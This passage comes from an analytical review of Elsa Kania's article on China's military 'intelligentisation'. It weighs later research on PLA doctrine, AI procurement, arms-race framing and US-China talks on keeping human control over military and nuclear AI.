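Qi also expects AI to blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. If AI helped conventional missiles destroy nuclear forces, the state under attack might feel pressure to use its remaining nuclear weapons before it lost them. The same "use it or lose it" pressure could arise in cyberspace, where each side may have to disable the other's systems before its own stop working.

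Because AI depends on past data, a program trained on an opponent's earlier behaviour may not recognise a new tactic or may mistake a bluff for an attack. It might also give no understandable reason for its conclusion, leaving officers little basis for accepting or rejecting it. Qi therefore doubts that having a human in the loop is enough. Software that selects the information a commander sees has already shaped the decision. He does see some benefit in AI-supported war games, which could show leaders how their actions might escalate a crisis.

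Qi's 2021 claims that AI lacked common sense and could only match statistical patterns have dated, because general-purpose models have since become far more capable. His argument about the dangers of AI succeeding may now deserve more weight than his argument about it failing, though an enemy can still deceive more capable systems.

### Is it an arms race?

Kania told Gady that she was "absolutely exhausted" by talk of an "AI arms race". Her main objection is that AI is a general technology, not a weapon. Militaries can use it for anything from aircraft maintenance to missile guidance, so nobody can count it as they would count warheads. American and Chinese researchers were also still collaborating extensively. In 2018, for example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced partnerships with the Chinese companies iFlytek and SenseTime. Kania also worried that the phrase "arms race"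 would distract Americans from the long-term economic competition, which she considered the foundation of the rivalry.

There is still a good case for calling this competition an arms race. The usual test is whether rivals build up their forces in response to each other, which they can do without identical weapons or an agreed way of counting them. There is considerable evidence of such a response. Chinese articles on military AI increased rapidly from 2015–16, after the United States had announced the Third Offset and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. According to figures Qi cites, the Pentagon's unclassified AI budget grew from $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021, while American strategy was turning towards competition with China and Russia. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that Japan and other neighbours might also seek new weapons to match or deter a PLA equipped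 with AI.

Although talk of an AI arms race exasperates Kania, she wrote in the Hoover Institution essay that competition could worsen "arms racing dynamics" in military uses of AI, and that the US and Chinese militaries might compromise on safety as a result. She objects mainly to treating AI as a single race that one country can win. The term "arms race" is more useful for particular weapons, such as drone swarms and the defences against them, where each side can see roughly what it is responding to. Qi calls the issue "open and definitional", but he warns that presenting military AI as a national contest adds to distrust.

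### Kania's advice and what governments have done

Most of Kania's advice to the United States is about its own strengths. She told Gady that it should invest in research and education and stay open to immigrants, whom she considered vital to the American economy. She feared that political hostility to immigration and scientific expertise would waste this advantage. American officials should also study China's weaknesses as carefully as its ambitions, because overestimating a rival can lead to bad decisions, just as underestimating one can.

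She also called for practical talks on AI safety and strategic stability. China and the United States would both suffer from an accidental war, and both face a threat from criminals and terrorists who could use cheap drones and openly available AI. In her 2020 paper, she added that the United States should monitor Chinese exports of autonomous weapons. Kania was also concerned that the PLA might rush unsafe weapons into service, partly because it had published no policy on how it tested them. This is weak evidence, because a secretive military may have testing rules it doesn't publish.

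CSET likewise recommended talks and advised the United States not to rush into unpredictable weapons. It gave the example that using AI surveillance to track China's mobile missile launchers might be militarily useful but could make China fear for its ability to retaliate. CSET also wanted to restrict the PLA's access to advanced chips, data and skilled people. These aims are hard to combine because Chinese experts already cite the technological gap as a reason to speed up their own programmes. Qi proposed that the two governments agree not to attack each other's nuclear command systems or use autonomous weapons against each other's nuclear forces, though he thought such steps unlikely in the near term.

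Diplomats have had to deal with disagreements over how to define autonomous weapons. In April 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that could not be stopped once activated, were indiscriminate in their effects and could learn beyond human expectations. Kania pointed out that no military seemed to want a weapon like that, so China could support the ban and continue developing the autonomous weapons it did want. The Pentagon uses a much broader definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

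The two governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, the White House reported that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check compliance. It also did not rule out using AI for early warning or for advising leaders, where Kania and Qi expect many of the dangerous errors to arise.

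In September 2026, after another summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China Agree to "Super Intelligence" Dialogue amid AI Tensions*. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI Arms Race Has a New Front* (December 2026), reports that China, in its account of the discussion, called for keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

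Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If both governments confirmed it, it would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Voice of America reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on Human Control of Military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. It is also unclear from Bessent's wording whether a person must approve each attack or only supervise a system that chooses its own targets.

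## How has the article been received, and how have its claims held up?

Scholars have tended to cite Kania's article without debating it, and nobody appears to have published a sustained critique. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, list it among ten works on how China and Russia think about military AI. They note that few scholars had compared the two countries, but they do not dispute Kania's findings about China. They read Chinese books, journals and newspapers from January 2014 to October 2024, which extends her kind of evidence by about five years. They found that Chinese authors still hoped to leap ahead, and that many thought a first mover could challenge American dominance even if it had intelligentised only a small part of its forces.

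Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, cites the article to support the idea that China may field swarms and AI-driven command systems early because it lacks the legal and ethical limits of democracies. Kania herself doubted in 2017 that the PLA would move to full autonomy soon, and later research also casts doubt on Mayer's idea. CSET found in 2024 that many Chinese experts worried about untrustworthy AI escalating a war, killing civilians or attacking their own side. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found similar warnings in the *PLA Daily*, including calls to keep humans in the loop.

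Specialists also draw on Kania's other work. Later in 2021, Pollpeter and Kerrigan cited her 2020 paper on AI weapons but not this article.

### What officers write and what the PLA buys

An officer's essay on future war may describe things the PLA never builds or buys, and several researchers have raised this problem about the whole field. In a study that predates Kania's article, Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University called Chinese writing on AI and the revolution in military affairs "largely abstract and speculative", as quoted in Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation*. In its survey of Chinese experts, CSET warned that strategic plans are poor guides to practice and that sceptics may dismiss Beijing's statements as "cheap talk". It therefore read people closer to the work, such as engineers, but they too may be guessing or seeking funding.

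Some scholars also doubt that AI amounts to a revolution in military affairs. Puranen and Kukkola cite Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, who wrote in 2023 in the same journal that had published Kania's article. In this view, "narrow" AI is too brittle to do much more than monitor data and operate drones under supervision. This claim, like Qi Haotian's similar ones, has become outdated as general-purpose models have improved.

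Two other studies read the same sort of text more systematically than Kania did. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, at the research organisation CNA, worked from 52 Chinese articles and found that the PLA did not yet have an official understanding of intelligent warfare. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* ran in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentisation. Forty discussed AI in military decisions, 27 discussed unmanned weapons and only ten discussed awareness of the battlefield. A full count shows how common a theme is, which a selection of quotations cannot. But the *PLA Daily* is also Kania's largest single source, so Takagi's agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

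Takagi's answer to the question in his title is mixed. He found that the newspaper's writers knew that AI needs large amounts of good data, that enemies will feed it false information and that language models may give useless answers on unfamiliar military matters. They were still optimistic because they expected AI to create a new kind of war in which many old problems would disappear. One argument compares these problems to the horse manure on London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped mattering once cars replaced horses. Takagi is wary of this reasoning. In the 1920s the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombing cities could win wars by itself, and the Second World War proved him wrong.

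For CSET's 2024 study, the author looked specifically for doubts, reading 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrating on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. They worried about cybersecurity, communications in a major war, sensors, data and weak testing standards. Some may not have known about secret programmes that had already solved a problem they raised, but censorship would tend to make published criticism milder than private criticism.

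Contracts are better evidence because they show where the money went. CSET complained in October 2021 that most analyses of military AI dealt with what states hoped to do rather than what they could do now. To address this, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, collected 66,207 procurement records from PLA units and state-owned defence companies, dated late March to early December 2020. About a quarter were classified, so the researchers searched 18,354 public equipment contracts of all kinds and found that 343, or about 1.9 per cent, were related to AI or autonomy.

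Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. Both the estimate and the count of 343 contracts are uncertain. The search terms included "automatic" and "unmanned", which can describe equipment with little AI in it, while the classified contracts may have covered the most advanced systems. Even so, the study partly answers the "cheap talk" objection, since the PLA was already paying for AI when Kania's article came out. The PLA's purchases were more modest than the theory. It mainly bought AI to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would need maintenance, conduct information warfare, and help vehicles navigate and recognise targets.

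*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a newer CSET study, identified more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, but none was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply.

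Fedasiuk and colleagues counted 343 contracts awarded over eight months, while Probasco and colleagues counted 9,000 requests over two years and included data collection and virtual reality, so the difference between the two figures should not be read as growth. A request shows only that somebody in the PLA wanted something, and Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell how many of the projects worked or entered service. They also withhold references to individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their reading.

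### Has intelligentisation become doctrine?

Intelligentisation has become a firm goal of the Chinese leadership, but it has not replaced informatised war as the official basis of Chinese strategy. Takagi counts three mentions of it by Xi at the Party Congress of October 2022, but wrongly says it did not come up at the 2017 Congress. Xi called for faster intelligentisation there too, so the 2022 speech gave more weight to an existing policy.

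The National Defence University also published a new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* in 2020. Mayer calls the book a "decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentised warfare the dominant model of future conflict. That is too strong a claim to make about a textbook. Puranen and Kukkola cite the same edition among the official sources that describe war as only in the earliest phase of intelligentisation. They also report that the PLA's strategic guidelines still name informatised war as the kind it must prepare for.

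Xi's recent language is also cautious. In July 2026 he told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). He also asked for further work on networked information systems, which belong to the informatised stage. Some Chinese authors expect the change to take decades. Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, in a 2021 book discussed by Puranen and Kukkola, expected AI to handle routine tasks such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, and small autonomous swarms to fight with less human control around the 2050s. They gave no date for AI that commands whole formations.

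AI has entered Chinese doctrine under another name, "multi-domain precision warfare", which Probasco and colleagues, drawing on the Pentagon, describe as the PLA's "core operational concept". The PLA would use AI to help find weak points in an enemy's networks of sensors, commanders and weapons, and then strike those points. This looks much like the informatised war with more intelligent equipment that Jia Zifang and Wang Dong predicted in 2020.

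### Is China's path different from America's?

Kania expected China's approach to differ from American initiatives because of its culture, organisation and the wars it plans to fight. Later evidence supports her claims about the PLA's purposes better than her claims about its technology.

The American and Chinese militaries are pursuing closely parallel technology. The Pentagon is trying to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services in one network, a project called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Puranen and Kukkola think the PLA is arguably building its own version. Chinese authors, like American advocates of "mosaic warfare", also predict that loose groups of people and small unmanned systems will gradually replace large, expensive ships and aircraft. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that the PLA regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for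 AI.

Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

The PLA's choice of problems is more distinctive. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. These fit a war near China's coast. Others concerned deepfakes, psychological warfare and the surveillance of individuals, which go beyond what the US military usually counts as command and intelligence work.

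Organisation matters most in command. Many armed forces want software that helps commanders decide, and the United States, Israel and Ukraine already have some. Probasco and colleagues suggest that distrust of its own officers' judgement gives the PLA an extra reason to want such software. Mayer likewise argues that the PLA sees AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, whereas Western armies try to give junior commanders more freedom. If so, similar software could strengthen a Chinese general's control over his subordinates and help an American captain act without waiting for orders.

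Culture has less support as a separate cause. Puranen and Kukkola found that Chinese authors expected AI to transform war, while Russian authors treated it more as a useful tool. The two groups share Marxist roots and a rival, so the contrast suggests that national traditions matter. But Puranen and Kukkola also mention that China is a rising power, which could explain its optimism equally well. They also compared China with Russia, whereas Kania's claim is about China and the United States.

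### Do the obstacles remain?

Military-civil fusion has improved the most since Kania described its problems. Most of the 273 AI suppliers that Fedasiuk and colleagues identified were private technology companies founded after 2010. Kania told Minnich in a July 2025 interview that the policy had brought "greater success" in helping start-ups sell to the PLA (*China's Military Bet on the Future*, 2025). But many of the procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 still required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest companies.

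The PLA still has difficulty with data, people and trust. Nouwens listed unreliable data, shortages of talent, bias and political risk as significant obstacles to AI in command, and she thought an AI "command brain" was a long way off. The PLA hopes that the simulations it uses to train officers will also produce data for the software. But if the simulations' designers have misjudged how an enemy would behave, both the officers and the software will learn the mistake.

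Access to chips has become a larger problem as the United States has tightened its export controls. Some of the PLA's procurement requests are for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and others are for language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on American hardware. These requests show that at least part of the PLA still prefers American chips, but they don't show how many it obtained. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the controls have slowed China "to some degree". CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) argues for restricting access and also uses procurement documents as evidence.

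The political obstacles look worse than they did in 2021. Xi's purges have removed more than 100 officials since 2022 and cut the Central Military Commission from seven members to two, including Xi, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). Stephen Rosen's theory holds that innovation depends on senior officers staying long enough to promote younger ones with the same ideas, which the purges make harder. But Nouwens suggests that leaders who doubt their generals' loyalty may use AI in command to bypass them.

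Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, interviewed military personnel and officials from the United States and five Asia-Pacific countries or territories who had dealt with the PLA. They concluded that in wartime the PLA could struggle with joint operations and with targets it had not planned for, both of which AI is supposed to help with. They also describe the risk that corrupt officers will falsify training certificates and maintenance records, which would then be poor data for AI to learn from. They set out to find weaknesses, to balance work that stresses Chinese strengths, and they acknowledge that the PLA has improved almost across the board.

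### Has the PLA overtaken the United States anywhere?

Drones are the most likely area for a Chinese advantage. Kania told Minnich that "the balance may be tilting in China's favor" because the PLA was adopting unmanned and autonomous systems on such a large scale. She thought its interest in swarms was real and pointed to China's enormous capacity for making drones. She also warned that much of the publicly available information describes hopes, and that the mix of hype and real progress varied from one technology to another.

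Any lead of this kind would depend heavily on manufacturing, since a military can build thousands of drones and have people fly most of them by remote control. This fits Kania's 2020 finding that China's AI weapons had grown out of its existing strengths in drones and missiles. It also gives some support to Liu Guozhi's idea of "overtaking on the bend", because large numbers of cheap drones could matter even if their software is ordinary.

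The software has advanced too. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a PLA exercise in which a system made by state-owned Norinco sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, planned the strikes and passed firing information to the weapons. This goes well beyond the formation flights of 2016 and 2017 because it connects finding a target with attacking it. But an exercise with a new product does not show that ordinary units have the system.

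Broader military comparisons provide little evidence about AI. The Pentagon's latest annual report called China's military buildup "historic" (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). In December 2026, a Washington consultancy calculated that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States (CBS News, *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*). Most of that money may go on ships, aircraft and missiles. Probasco and colleagues judge that China still trails the United States in the most advanced AI models, but warn that the US military could be slower to put AI to use.

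According to Lee's *Overtaking on the Curve?*, most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones seemed to think, as of 2023, that the PLA was far from any revolutionary use of AI. Undersea warfare shows how slowly investment can change the balance. In 2020, Fedasiuk and colleagues found PLA laboratories working on autonomous underwater vehicles and surveillance, and expected China to spend the next five to ten years trying to erode the American lead. The requests of 2023 and 2024 show that the effort continued. In November 2026, Jones and colleagues still called submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel".
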